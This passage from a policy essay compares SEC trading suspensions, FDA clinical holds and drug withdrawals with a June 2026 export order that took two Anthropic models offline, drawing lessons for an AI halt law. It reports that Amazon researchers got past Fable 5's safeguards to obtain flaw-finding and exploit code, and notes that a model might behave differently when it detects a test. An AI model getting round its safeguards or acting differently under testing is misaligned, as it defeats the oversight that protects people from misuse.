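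The requirement of imprudence would be harder to adapt. The agencies kept it so that a bank would not face an order merely for taking a risk that went badly. AI developers have few settled standards of prudence, and a careful developer that followed all of them could still build a dangerous model. If the halt law required proof of carelessness, officials would have to leave that model running while they argued about whether its developer had been careless.

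## Suspending trading in a security

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US stock markets, can stop trading in a company's shares without warning, a judge's approval, or proof that the company did anything wrong. Each suspension ends automatically after ten business days, which is the main limit on this power. For more than 30 years the SEC renewed its suspensions as often as it liked, until the Supreme Court stopped the practice in 1978. Even so, some shares have recently stayed off the market for months because stock exchanges continued the SEC's suspensions.

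### What section 12(k) allows

Under section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934, the SEC may suspend trading in a security if "in its opinion the public interest and the protection of investors so require". Brokers then may not trade the security or encourage others to. Because the test is the SEC's own opinion, someone challenging a suspension has little to disprove. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin* lists the usual grounds: a lack of up-to-date information about the company, doubts about what it has published, and doubts about the trading itself, such as signs of manipulation. Staff prepare suspensions in secret to protect their investigation. Secrecy also protects companies that the SEC investigates but takes no action against.

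*Section 12(k) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934* also gives the SEC two broader powers. The SEC can suspend all trading in the country for up to 90 calendar days, but the order takes effect only after the president has told the SEC that he does not disapprove. In an emergency, such as a sudden and excessive swing in prices, the SEC can also change its rules or impose new ones without the usual procedure. Such an order lasts up to ten business days, or a total of 30 calendar days if the SEC finds that the emergency continues and extends it, and the president can end it. After the September 11 attacks, a bill described in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Emergency Securities Response Act* (2001) would have let emergency orders last up to 90 calendar days in some circumstances, but Congress chose the 30-day limit in 2004.

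Anyone hurt by the suspension of a single security can ask the SEC to end it early. The SEC's rule, *Summary suspensions pursuant to Exchange Act Section 12(k)(1)(A)*, requires a sworn petition with specific facts. The SEC may hold a hearing or decide from written filings, and the rule sets no deadline for its decision. In June 2026, the SEC denied a small company's request to end a ten-day suspension imposed during the COVID-19 pandemic, years after it had expired, according to Law360's *SEC's Peirce Says Trade Suspension Appeals Belong In Court*. Commissioner Hester Peirce wrote separately that suspended companies can go straight to a federal appeals court.

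A company may still want a suspension lifted years later because it can affect small stocks even after it ends. Many of these stocks trade "over the counter", through dealers rather than on an exchange. Once a suspension ends, a dealer generally cannot publish a price for the stock until it has checked the company's accounts and filed a form with the industry's self-regulator. If no dealer is willing to do this, the shares may be worthless.

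Going straight to court would rarely bring quick relief. Section 12(k) bars a court from staying an SEC order unless a panel of judges has held a hearing and found the order arbitrary or otherwise unlawful. Few courts could do that within ten business days.

### The 37 orders against Canadian Javelin

On November 29, 1973, the SEC suspended trading in the shares of Canadian Javelin, a mining company, apparently because the company had put out misleading press releases. It renewed the suspension every ten days until January 26, 1975. Three months later, when the Royal Canadian Mounted Police were investigating alleged manipulation of the shares, the SEC suspended trading again, with 37 consecutive orders that ran from April 29, 1975, to May 2, 1976.

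Samuel Sloan, an investor who owned 13 shares and had traded many more, challenged both series. An appeals court dismissed his first case after the SEC offered him a hearing. The SEC did not hold the hearing, so he sued again on April 23, 1976. Nine days later the SEC let the last order lapse, and then argued that the case was moot, meaning there was no longer a live dispute to decide.

The Supreme Court decided *SEC v. Sloan* (1978) even though the suspensions had ended. Courts can hear a dispute that has ended if the government's action was too short for them to review in time and the same person can reasonably expect to face it again. Canadian Javelin had been in trouble so often that Sloan could reasonably expect another series of suspensions. A company with an otherwise clean record whose stock the SEC had suspended once might fail this test, although lasting damage to its stock could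 give it another ground for continuing the case.

All nine justices ruled against the SEC. Justice William Rehnquist, writing for six of them, read the law as allowing a suspension of at most ten days for any one set of circumstances. Under the SEC's reading, the agency could have kept a stock off the market indefinitely, with no hearing, by reconsidering the matter every ten days. The same act required notice and a hearing before longer measures, such as suspending a security's registration for up to a year. Rehnquist concluded that the short suspension was meant to give the SEC time to prepare one of those measures or ask a court for an injunction.

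The SEC objected that injunctions take time and evidence, and that courts can issue them only against wrongdoers. It added that a suspension could protect investors while information spread. Rehnquist pointed out that the SEC had sought an injunction against Canadian Javelin when it first suspended the company's shares. He added that if investors lacked information, the SEC could publish what it knew after ten days and let them decide. The SEC also argued that it had renewed suspensions since 1944 and that a Senate committee had accepted the practice in 1963, but the Court held that neither fact could override the statute.

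Justice William Brennan noted in a separate opinion that one suspension had lasted 13 years. He wrote that the SEC's public notices mostly repeated the words of the statute and gave no reasons, yet the agency had told Sloan to state under oath why its undisclosed conclusions were wrong. The Court had left open whether a new emergency could justify a second suspension. Brennan feared the ruling would have no force unless the SEC explained each order, because nobody can tell whether the grounds are new without knowing the old ones. Justice Harry Blackmun thought the SEC might sometimes need a second ten days, for example if it could not warn the public about a manipulation in time, but he agreed that a year without explanation was too long.

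An AI halt law that copied only the ten-day limit would therefore leave a large gap. If an official could halt a model over one laboratory result and renew the order by citing the same result, the limit would barely restrain the official. It would also hinder a developer who challenged the order, since the order might expire before a court could rule and the court might then treat the case as moot.

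### The ban on short selling in 2008

Short sellers borrow shares and sell them, expecting to buy them back later for less. After Lehman Brothers failed, officials feared that short selling was driving down bank shares and frightening the banks' lenders. On September 18, 2008, the SEC used its emergency power to ban most short selling in about 800 financial stocks. Exchanges then added others, including General Electric and General Motors, which had large lending businesses, and the list grew to nearly 1,000. The SEC extended the ban once, and it ended on October 8, after 14 trading days.

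*Shackling Short Sellers* (Boehmer, Jones and Zhang, 2013) matched the banned stocks with stocks that investors could still sell short, using characteristics such as size and trading volume, and compared how the two groups changed when the ban began. Short selling in the largest banned stocks fell by about 77%. Trading in the banned stocks also became more expensive, as the gap between buyers' and sellers' prices widened and individual trades moved prices further. Prices also swung more within the day. The smallest quarter of the stocks showed little effect.

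The evidence on share prices, which the ban was meant to support, is harder to interpret. The stocks on the original list rose, but investors were learning at the same time about the Treasury's plan to buy banks' bad assets. That plan may explain the rise, because stocks that the exchanges added to the list later showed no similar gain. Comparing stocks under the ban with similar stocks outside it cannot fully separate the plan's effect from the ban's, because the ban covered nearly all the important banks and left few comparable stocks.

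The SEC's chairman, Christopher Cox, told Reuters at the end of December 2008 that the costs of that year's short-selling ban appeared to outweigh the benefits and that, knowing what it now knew, the Commission would not impose it again. When share prices collapsed in March 2020, several European regulators banned short selling, but the SEC did not.

Automatic expiry limited the harm from what was probably a mistake, and the research gave officials a reason not to repeat it. An AI halt would be harder to learn from because an official would usually halt one or two models, with no large group of similar models to compare them with, and an attack that the halt prevented would leave no record.

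### How ten days became eight months

QMMM Holdings, a digital marketing company based in Hong Kong, sold its first shares on the Nasdaq exchange at $4 in July 2024. They traded between $1 and $4 for about a year. The price reached $207 in September 2025, after the company announced a cryptocurrency strategy and strangers promoted the stock on social media, then fell to $71 within a week, according to Cooley's *What Foreign Issuers Should Know About SEC Trading Suspensions* (2026).

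The SEC's *Order of Suspension of Trading* (2025) stopped trading in QMMM from 4:00 a.m. on September 29 to 11:59 p.m. on October 10. It cited "potential manipulation" by unknown persons whose recommendations appeared designed to inflate the stock's price and volume, and did not accuse QMMM of anything. The order is more informative than the notices Brennan criticised, but it gives the whole case in one long sentence with no evidence. Cooley found the orders for 13 other companies nearly identical.

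According to the SEC's bulletin for investors, a stock listed on an exchange resumes trading as soon as a suspension ends. But Nasdaq imposed its own halt on QMMM on October 11, and the shares did not trade again. Exchanges imposed their own halts on nearly all of the 14 companies that the SEC suspended between September 2025 and February 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's *SEC Foreign Firm Suspension Blitz Spurs Monthslong Trading Halts* (2026). Tejal Shah, a former SEC official who now works at Cooley, told Bloomberg that the timing suggested coordination behind the scenes. The SEC and Nasdaq declined to comment. In late April 2026, all 14 stocks were still halted, although every company denied involvement in any manipulation.

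A suspension can now also lead to permanent removal from the exchange. Nasdaq (2026) told the SEC in February that its rules did not let it delist a company because of misconduct by outsiders, and proposed a rule that would allow this if the SEC had first suspended the stock. It argued that a stock that outsiders can manipulate may have too few real buyers and sellers to belong on an exchange. The SEC approved the rule on June 3 in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC; Noticing of Filing of Amendment* (2026). Two weeks later, Nasdaq (2026) announced that it would use the rule to delist QMMM unless the company appealed. QMMM said that it would appeal and that Nasdaq had also cited a late annual report. By then, its shareholders had been unable to trade on the exchange for more than eight months.

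These suspensions are a small part of the power's history. The SEC averaged about 60 suspensions a year from 1959 to 1979, and only about eight of those involved stocks on the two main exchanges, according to *An Investigation of S. E. C. Trading Suspensions*. Before it suspended trading in QMMM and another company in September 2025, the SEC had not used the power since October 2024, according to Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *SEC Trading Suspensions of QMMM, SDM*. It then issued 12 suspensions by the end of 2025 and at least four more by mid-October 2026.

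Some politicians want to use the power for other purposes. In July 2026, Senator Rick Scott and Representative John Moolenaar asked the SEC to suspend a Chinese company's shares for ten business days whenever the government adds it to certain national-security lists. Hamilton & Associates Law Group's *Could the SEC Suspend Alibaba, Baidu, NIO and Other Chinese Military-Linked Stocks?* (2026) warns that this could be "a practical death sentence for a stock". Being on such a list does not in itself mean that investors have been misled or that anyone is manipulating the price, so the suspension would serve mainly as a penalty. It would usually be over before a court could rule against it.

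The SEC obeyed *Sloan* in QMMM's case by issuing one order and letting it expire. But the ruling does not stop an exchange from continuing the halt on its own authority. Similarly, after a ten-day halt on an AI model ended, cloud companies might refuse to run it, insurers to cover it, and government departments to buy it. They could have good reasons of their own, but if officials had privately asked them to refuse, the halt would in effect have no end date.

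### Whether ten days would be enough for AI

How much an official could learn about a model in ten business days depends on the question. If someone reports that a model carried out an attack, the official may be able to tell from the developer's logs within a day or two whether it did. Testers could also check in that time whether a new safeguard blocks a known method of misuse, if the developer cooperates. Finding out whether a model could help somebody make a biological weapon would be much harder, because it may take long experiments with human volunteers, and experts may still disagree about the results. Testing could take even longer if the model behaves differently when it detects a test.

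The SEC can leave some questions open when a suspension ends because investors can protect themselves by reading its warning and refusing to buy, as Rehnquist expected. Declining to use a dangerous AI model does not protect a hospital if criminals are using the model to attack its computers. Letting an AI halt expire while the danger is unresolved could therefore do more harm than letting a trading suspension expire. A strict time limit could also delay a halt if officials waited until they had a complete case before ordering one.

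That is a reason to copy both the limit and the bridge that Rehnquist described. An official could halt a model for ten days on preliminary evidence and use the time to seek a longer order from a judge or another independent body. If the official did not apply, or lost, the halt would end. This would work only if the law provided for the longer order and the judge or other body could rule in time. The SEC had such measures in the 1970s but still preferred to renew its suspensions because that was easier.

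A short limit could also reduce forbearance, because an official who can stop a model for only two weeks risks less by acting on incomplete evidence than one whose order might last a year. But the official also has less reason to be careful if no court is likely to examine the order. Publishing specific reasons on the first day would help, because critics could judge them even after the halt had ended.

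A ten-day suspension can permanently harm people other than its target. Ferris, Kumar and Wolfe (1992), in *The Effect of SEC-Ordered Suspensions on Returns, Volatility, and Trading Volume*, found that stocks suspended between 1963 and 1987 lost value permanently, though the result depended on the SEC's stated reason. Part of that loss may have come from bad news that would have emerged anyway. Shareholders bear the loss even if they bought before any manipulation began, and they cannot sell during the suspension to pay a debt or limit their losses. The company can usually keep operating. QMMM, for example, could still sell advertising. An AI halt would stop the product itself and cut off its customers.

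Those customers would probably have no constitutional right to a hearing. A halt law would protect them better if it copied the SEC's petition rule, which is open to any person harmed by a suspension. Sloan owned only 13 shares, but he could challenge a suspension that the company's managers might have preferred to settle quietly. A hospital could similarly tell an AI regulator that the halt had disabled its message-sorting system, and ask for an exemption that the developer had not thought to request. This would help only if the regulator answered within a day or two, so the law would need a deadline, which the SEC's rule lacks.

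## Placing a drug trial on hold

When the FDA, the US drug regulator, puts a clinical trial on hold, the trial stays stopped until the agency agrees that it may continue, whereas a trading suspension ends by itself after ten business days. The FDA can impose a hold without going to a judge or holding a hearing. Drug companies rarely fight a hold, mainly because they need the agency's permission to test a new drug on people and will need it again to sell the drug. The FDA has much less control over a product already on sale, and in July 2025 a company refused the agency's request to stop shipping one.

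### From application to hold

Anyone who wants to test a new drug on people, usually the company developing it, must first file an investigational new drug application describing the animal tests, the manufacturing process and the plan for the trial. Under the federal rules in the eCFR's *Investigational New Drug Application*, the company may begin the trial after 30 days without explicit approval, unless the FDA has ordered a hold. The Reagan-Udall Foundation (2026), a nonprofit that Congress created to support the FDA, reports that some trial sites still refuse to start until the agency has confirmed that they may.

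In 21 U.S.C. 355(i)(3), which dates from 1997, Congress let the FDA order a hold at any time, before or during a trial, if a drug poses an unreasonable risk to the people in the trial, or for other reasons set out in the agency's rules. For a first trial in people, the rules list these grounds:

- participants face "an unreasonable and significant risk of illness or injury";
- the doctors running the trial are not qualified to do so;
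- the brochure that tells those doctors about the drug is misleading or seriously incomplete;
- the application does not contain enough information to assess the risks; or
- the trial concerns a life-threatening disease and excludes men or women who could have children, because the drug might harm their fertility or offspring.

In later trials, the FDA can also stop a study whose design clearly cannot meet its aims.

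Officials can place a trial on hold because information is missing, without having to show that the drug is dangerous. FDA's *Clinical Hold Decision*, an agency handbook, says the drug centre uses a hold when it "does not believe, or cannot confirm" that a study avoids unreasonable risk. A company therefore gains nothing by running too few tests, just as a bank gains nothing by keeping records too poor for examiners to use.

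Officials are supposed to try to settle the problem with the company before ordering a hold, unless patients face immediate and serious risk. The head of the review division can give the order by telephone with a short explanation, and has up to 30 days to send the reasons in writing. According to FDA guidance, a hold can be complete or partial. A partial hold might cover only a high dose or one age group. If the trial is already running, no new patients may start on the drug, and those taking it should stop unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

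To restart the trial, the company has to correct the problem or persuade the agency that there isn't one. Once the company sends a complete response, the FDA must answer in writing within 30 days, a deadline that Congress also added in 1997. If the agency misses the deadline, the trial remains stopped. The company can appeal to more senior officials and suggest that they consult outside experts, but only a court can overrule the agency. When the FDA first wrote these procedures into its rules in 1987, a number of commenters objected to both the grounds for a hold and the process, according to the agency's *New Drug, Antibiotic, and Biologic Drug Product Regulations*.

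A hold can last for years. After one year, the FDA may declare the application inactive, and after five more it may propose to terminate it. The company has more rights at this stage than it had when the trial was stopped. Before terminating an application, the FDA normally has to give 30 days' notice and, if it rejects the company's reply, offer a hearing. It can terminate the application first only if there is an immediate and substantial danger to health, and it must still offer a hearing afterwards.

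### A hold on a children's trial

In 2019, researchers were testing the drug palovarotene in children with an inherited disease that causes benign growths on the bones. In trials of the same drug for another bone disease, some children's growth plates had closed too early, which can stop a child from growing. On December 4, the FDA ordered a partial hold covering patients under 14. According to *Palovarotene for patients with multiple hereditary exostosis*, this stopped all recruitment and dosing in the trial. On December 6, the researchers told the patients about the hold and asked them to keep attending their scheduled visits.

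The FDA had until January 3, 2020, to send its written reasons. If the company had submitted a complete response on January 20, for example, the agency would have had to answer by February 19. Instead, the trial ended 111 days after the hold began, on March 24.

The order ended this trial, but the company could still test the drug in older patients. In August 2023, the FDA approved palovarotene for the other bone disease in girls aged eight and older and boys aged ten and older, with a prominent warning about growth plates. The researchers could also keep examining the children from the trial after their last dose to learn whether the drug had harmed them. Similarly, an order to stop public use of an AI model could let the developer and outside experts keep testing it.

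The FDA can place a trial on hold on very little evidence. In January 2026, it stopped trials of two Regenxbio gene therapies after a preliminary analysis of one participant's brain tumour, according to BioWorld's *Items Tagged with 'clinical hold'*. Both therapies use the same type of virus to carry a gene into cells, so a danger in one might have been present in the other. An AI regulator could likewise have to judge whether a danger found in one model is present in another built from the same base.

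Sometimes the suspicion turns out to be wrong. Clinical Leader (2024), a trade publication, describes a partial hold on a sickle cell treatment for patients under 18, after one of them developed persistent anaemia. The cause was an inherited condition. The FDA lifted the hold once the company agreed to screen future patients for it.

### Why companies seldom sue or keep the hold secret

A company can challenge a hold in court, but judges usually defer to the FDA on scientific questions. The drug maker Vanda sued in February 2019, after the FDA limited patients to 12 weeks on an experimental stomach drug until the company completed a nine-month animal study, which in practice meant a study in dogs. Vanda argued that the study was unnecessary. Almost a year later, a federal judge found the agency's explanation reasonable and ruled against the company.

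Submitting a complete response to the hold is faster than suing, because the FDA answers within 30 days. The company also has to work with the same officials until they decide whether it may sell the drug. Even a victory in court might not restart the trial, because each site needs an ethics committee's approval and doctors may not want to enrol patients in a study that the FDA considers unsafe. An AI developer whose product was already earning money would have more to gain from suing, unless it also needed the regulator's permission to release its next model.

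The public usually learns of a hold from the company. The FDA generally isn't allowed to disclose even that an application exists unless the company has already made it public, because the files contain trade secrets. A publicly traded company often announces a hold because investors could sue if it hid important news. A private company or a university usually doesn't have to disclose one.

This keeps most holds hidden from the public. A congressional letter published by the Office of Rep. Guthrie (2023) gives an average of 664 holds a year from 2017 to 2021. Harish Venkatesh, a student at the University of Southern California, found only 94 in the four years from January 2020, according to CGTLive's *Cell and Gene Therapy Trials Face Disproportionate Amount of Clinical Holds* (2024). The two counts cover different years and may define holds differently, but the gap is too large for those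 differences to be the main explanation. Outsiders therefore cannot easily check whether the FDA treats similar companies alike. If an AI regulator stopped models before release under the same secrecy, other developers might not hear of a danger that their own models shared.

### How often holds occur and how long they last

The best figures come from Lapteva and Pariser of the FDA, who examined all 1,410 first applications that its drug centre received in fiscal year 2013. Officials put 125 (8.9%) on hold within the first 30 days, and more than half of those became active within a year. The most common reasons concerned how the company made the drug, followed by the plan for the trial and then the animal tests. Universities fared about as well as companies, and drugs for rare diseases about as well as drugs for common ones. These figures show that the FDA lets most trials start on time and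 that companies can often fix the problems it finds, but they cannot show how many of the 125 trials would have hurt someone.

A later study covered 33 holds that companies announced on their cell and gene therapies between January 2020 and December 2022. Fifteen involved therapies that use adeno-associated viruses, a common way of delivering genes, and nine involved immune cells modified to attack cancer. By the end of the study, the FDA had lifted about 80% of the holds, after an average of 6.2 months. The true average must be longer, because that figure leaves out the holds still in force. The most common trigger was a patient's death or another harmful event, and the FDA most often asked for changes to the trial plan.

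The two studies report different reasons for holds partly because Lapteva and Pariser counted holds on first applications, when few if any patients had taken the drug. Companies are also more likely to announce a hold that follows a death than one over missing paperwork.

Holds have probably become more common. The drug centre imposed 380 in fiscal year 2022, its highest total in 12 years, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Tweaks IND Clinical Hold Policy As Number Of Holds Rises*. A separate centre for biological products reviews cell and gene therapies, and holds on those fell to 70 in 2022, less than half the number in 2018. These figures are hard to reconcile with the congressional letter's claim that the biological products centre imposed 90% of all holds.

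The letter's other complaint, that the FDA should not use holds to gain more time for review, is more plausible. Critics quoted in Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* suspected the agency of doing this, and one said that its questions always arrived at the last moment. Peter Marks, who then ran the biological products centre, attributed the number of holds to more trials, inexperienced companies and incomplete applications, but acknowledged that his staff's workload also played a part. If a trial can start automatically on day 31, a reviewer who is still unsure on day 29 has a strong reason to order a hold. An AI law with a short automatic deadline would create the same pressure, especially if the regulator had too few staff.

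Companies also change their behaviour to avoid holds. The Reagan-Udall Foundation found that many do months of extra work to submit far more data than the FDA requires, because a hold can frighten investors. Experts at its meeting wanted the agency to use the name "notice of additional information requested" for holds ordered before anyone has taken the drug, without changing their legal effect. They also asked it to let companies respond before it orders a hold. Under the rules, officials are usually supposed to try this already, so the request suggests that they don't always do it.

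### The push for faster first trials

In 2026, the US government began to loosen the rules for early trials, largely because it feared losing them to China and Australia. The 30-day wait is a small part of the delay. HHS's *Operation TrialBlazer* (2026), a plan from the department that includes the FDA, reports an average of 380 days between a company's request for a first meeting and its application. Ethics reviews and contracts can then take up to 13 more months. The plan focuses on telling companies what they can leave out of an application, which the FDA thinks could save them 6 to 12 months.

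The FDA also announced the final design of a pilot programme on September 15 (FDA, 2026). Approved outside institutions, such as university hospitals, will help companies prepare their applications, and the agency will review each part as it arrives. Companies had until October 30 to apply, and BioCentury expected the first applications under the pilot in 2027 (*FDA moving fast on expedited IND pilot*, 2026). The agency would keep its power to impose a hold (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Proposes Expedited Investigational New Drug Pilot Program*, 2026).

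The FDA proposed a more radical change in its 2027 budget request, a "clinical trial notification pathway" as an alternative to the full application, according to BioSpace's *FDA's 2027 Budget Proposes Permanent Rare Disease Vouchers, Easier Entry to Clinic*. Australia already has such a system. A company there notifies the national regulator, which does not assess the data at that stage, and an ethics committee does the scientific review. This is quicker, but a regulator that has not assessed the data will know less if something goes wrong.

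### Once the product is on sale

A company that wants to sell a drug has to prove that it is safe and effective. Once the drug is approved, the government has to start the process of withdrawing approval. Under the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, reproduced in the Social Security Administration's *P.L. 75–717* (1938), officials must first give the company notice and an opportunity for a hearing, and must find that the evidence justifies withdrawal. In safety cases, the FDA has to produce new evidence that raises serious questions, and the company then has to show that the drug is safe. The drug normally stays on the market during this process.

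Withdrawing a drug's approval can take years. In October 2020, the FDA's drug centre proposed withdrawing approval of Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, because a large trial had found no benefit. The agency held a hearing two years later and withdrew the approval in April 2023. The seizures that the Supreme Court allowed in *Ewing* are faster, but they target particular unlawful goods and leave the drug's approval in place.

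The act lets the health secretary suspend a drug's approval before any hearing if there is an "imminent hazard to the public health". The secretary must make this decision personally and then offer the company an expedited hearing. Joseph Califano used the power in July 1977 against phenformin, a diabetes drug that could cause a deadly build-up of acid in the blood. The FDA had already begun the ordinary withdrawal process, but Califano decided that patients could not safely wait for it to finish.

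Califano considered how severe and likely the harm was, what would happen to patients who had to stop taking the drug, whether other treatments existed, and whether the ordinary process would probably end in withdrawal. He then delayed the suspension for about 90 days so that doctors could move patients to other treatments. Some doctors sued to keep phenformin available, but a federal judge refused to block the order. Health secretaries have hardly used the power since. The FDA can often persuade a company to withdraw a dangerous drug voluntarily, and a secretary who acts alone takes all the blame for a mistake.

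| | Clinical hold | Ordinary withdrawal | Imminent-hazard suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Head of an FDA review division | FDA | Health secretary personally |
| What starts it | Risk, or too little information to judge it | New evidence against the drug | Finding of an imminent hazard |
| Hearing | None required | Offered before withdrawal | Offered after suspension |
| Use in the meantime | Stopped, with possible exceptions for current patients | Usually continues | Stops when the order takes effect |

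Sarepta sold Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys the muscles. Two teenagers who could no longer walk died of liver failure after receiving it, and Sarepta stopped supplying it for such patients. A man in a trial of another Sarepta gene therapy then died in a similar way. On July 18, 2025, the FDA put trials of Sarepta's treatments for that man's group of diseases on hold. The hold took effect without the company's consent. The same day, the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys, but the company refused, arguing that there was no new sign of danger for patients who could still walk.

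Three days later, Sarepta agreed to pause shipments, saying it needed to keep a productive relationship with the FDA. The agency was also investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil. On July 28, after concluding that Elevidys had not caused his death, the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk. In November, it limited the product to those patients and added its strongest type of warning. The later evidence therefore partly supported both sides.

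Elevidys is a biological product, so a different law applied, under which the FDA could have suspended Sarepta's licence if it found a danger to health. It never had to make that finding because the company gave way, so there was no order for a court to review, as with the banks that Paulson pressed to take capital in 2008. The FDA had halted an early trial of the same therapy in 2018 and lifted that hold about two months later, according to the Pink Sheet. By 2025, families were waiting for treatment and Sarepta depended on the sales, so both had much more to lose from a pause.

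### How well this fits an AI halt

A hold works well because the FDA already has the company's file, knows whom to call and can expect reports of injuries. The company must report an unexpected death or life-threatening reaction to the drug within seven days, and other serious, unexpected reactions within 15. An AI regulator that could halt models but had no right to such reports would often learn of a danger from the news.

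Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written a history of the FDA, and Carson Ezell examined whether the agency's methods would suit frontier AI in *An FDA for AI?* (2024). They define approval regulation as a system in which a company must carry out certain experiments before the government will license its product. They see several problems with copying it for AI:

- It is hard to say what the product is. A drug is a fixed substance, but developers can retrain a model, and customers can connect it to new tools.
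- Nobody can put reliable probabilities on some of the possible harms.
- The risks can spread to people who never used the model.
- Many companies may share responsibility, from the developer of a model to the businesses that adapt it.

Carpenter and Ezell don't rule out that approval could work. They expect better tests, and experience with other kinds of AI regulation, to solve some of these problems.

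Their objections count more against a full approval system than against a hold. Approving a model requires an official to decide that it is safe enough for general use, while ordering a hold requires only a specific reason for delay. An AI law could require developers to file their test results and wait a fixed time before a release, which could then go ahead unless the regulator objected. The regulator would still need a rule for which changes to a model require a new filing. Requiring one for every small update would overwhelm its staff, but exempting all updates would let a developer add a dangerous ability after the review.

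Testing a finished model with a limited group of outside users is the stage of AI development most like a clinical trial. The developer can watch what happens, stop access and make changes before millions of people depend on the model. Internal use is less similar because a model that writes a company's software may already be doing valuable work. Training is more like laboratory research, although some dangers could arise before any outsider has used the model. A publicly available model resembles a marketed drug, though published weights are harder to recall than any drug.

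The comparison with a drug trial has limits. The FDA can let a somewhat risky trial go ahead because the participants are few, generally 20 to 80 in the first phase, and have agreed to the risk. People attacked by a criminal using an AI model have not agreed to the risk, and a test with 50 users could still harm thousands of others. That is a reason to let an AI regulator order a hold based on weaker evidence when the danger extends beyond the testers.

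Delay also hurts an AI developer more than a drug company. A successful drug may sell for many years, so a six-month hold usually takes away a small part of its commercial life, but six months could be most of the time a frontier model is worth buying. A rule that copied the FDA's procedure, with 30 days for written reasons and another 30 to answer a request to lift the hold, could do serious damage even if the regulator met every deadline and granted the first request.

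Before release, a regulator can reasonably require the developer to show that it has tested for a serious danger, since no customer relies on the model yet. After release, the regulator should have to produce evidence of the danger and consider what will happen to existing users. It could close the model to new customers immediately but give a hospital already using it a few weeks to replace it, much as the FDA can stop recruitment for a trial while letting some patients continue treatment. If the model were helping people carry out attacks, the regulator might have to cut off most users at once.

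## The June 2026 order that took two AI models offline

In June 2026, US officials used an export law to try to stop two of Anthropic's models. No US agency had a power over AI models like the FDA's clinical hold. The Commerce Department told Anthropic it needed a licence to give any foreigner access to the models. Anthropic could not tell its foreign users from its American ones, so it switched both models off for everybody. Both came back within three weeks, after negotiations, and no court ruled on whether the order was lawful.

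### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, went only to a small group of trusted organisations for defensive work. Fable 5 went to the public with extra protections against misuse. Before the release, Anthropic's staff, outside testers and the US and British governments had spent thousands of hours looking for ways around those protections, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). A person close to the company told Reuters that the US government had also approved the release (*US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*, 2026).

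Researchers at Amazon then got past some of the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Their report reached the government. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had taken the matter to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, later declined to confirm this to Congress, according to S&P Global (2026).

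At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter signed by Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The letter required the company to get a licence before giving either model to any foreign national anywhere in the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States. Lutnick threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if Anthropic disobeyed. The order took effect immediately, so Anthropic disabled both models for all users and kept its older ones running.

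Company staff met officials almost every day after that. On Sunday, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts, including leaders at Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to lift the restrictions. On June 18, four members of Congress, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026). They asked what evidence he had, whether anyone had first asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, and what would persuade him to lift the order.

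On June 26, Lutnick let Mythos 5 return to a list of approved US organisations and to Anthropic's foreign staff, but kept the restrictions on Fable 5. He also reserved the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). On June 30 he withdrew the controls on both models. Fable 5 returned the next day, 19 days after the shutdown.

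### An export law used as a halt power

The Commerce Department did not publish the June 12 letter when it sent it, so the first legal commentary was partly guesswork. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) correctly predicted that the department would rely on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, but pointed to a power in the act that concerns weapons of mass destruction. Reuters saw a copy of the letter on June 15, which showed that Lutnick had cited other grounds. The evidence behind those grounds has not been documented.

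Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, which tells a single firm that it needs a licence for exports that would not otherwise require one. The department had often sent such letters privately to companies selling chips or chipmaking equipment to particular customers in China. The letter to Anthropic was much broader and gave two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026).

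The first was a power to control "emerging and foundational technologies" that are essential to national security. The act lets the department begin with an interim control, such as a letter to one firm. But the power covers technologies that the government has identified through an interagency process with a period for public comment, according to the US Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*. Kessler told Congress that the order had not gone through an interagency review and did not need one. He compared it with the approval of export licences, for which other departments normally have to sign off. His comments do not settle whether the government had ever identified the two models as the act requires. The government's lawyers could instead rely on a separate provision in the US Code that lets the department tell firms individually that they need a licence.

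The second ground was a rule under which the department may require a licence if there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach military intelligence services in China, Russia or several other countries, according to the text published by its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS). Officials review applications under this rule with a presumption of refusal, so Anthropic could apply for a licence but had little reason to expect one.

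It is doubtful that either ground covered what Anthropic was doing. Its customers send requests to a model over the internet, and the model stays on computers that Anthropic or a cloud company controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS had taken the position that using software remotely is not an export. A bill in Congress would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators think it lacks that power now. Mayer Brown also knew of no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in the world.

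A rule based on nationality gives little protection unless the developer checks who its users are. Lutnick's defenders could point out that a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account as a Canadian, but the same officer could pose as an American. Export law also doesn't stop an American criminal from using the same model. The order cut off such people only because Anthropic could not separate its users by nationality.

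### What a court could have done

These doubts might have mattered less in court than in an ordinary case. The Administrative Procedure Act, which governs most federal agencies, requires public notice of new rules, sets the procedure for formal hearings, and lets judges overturn decisions that are arbitrary or exceed an agency's authority. The export act exempts nearly everything done under it from those provisions, according to the US Code. One exception covers civil penalties, so a firm could get a formal hearing if it disobeyed an order and faced a fine, but not if it complied.

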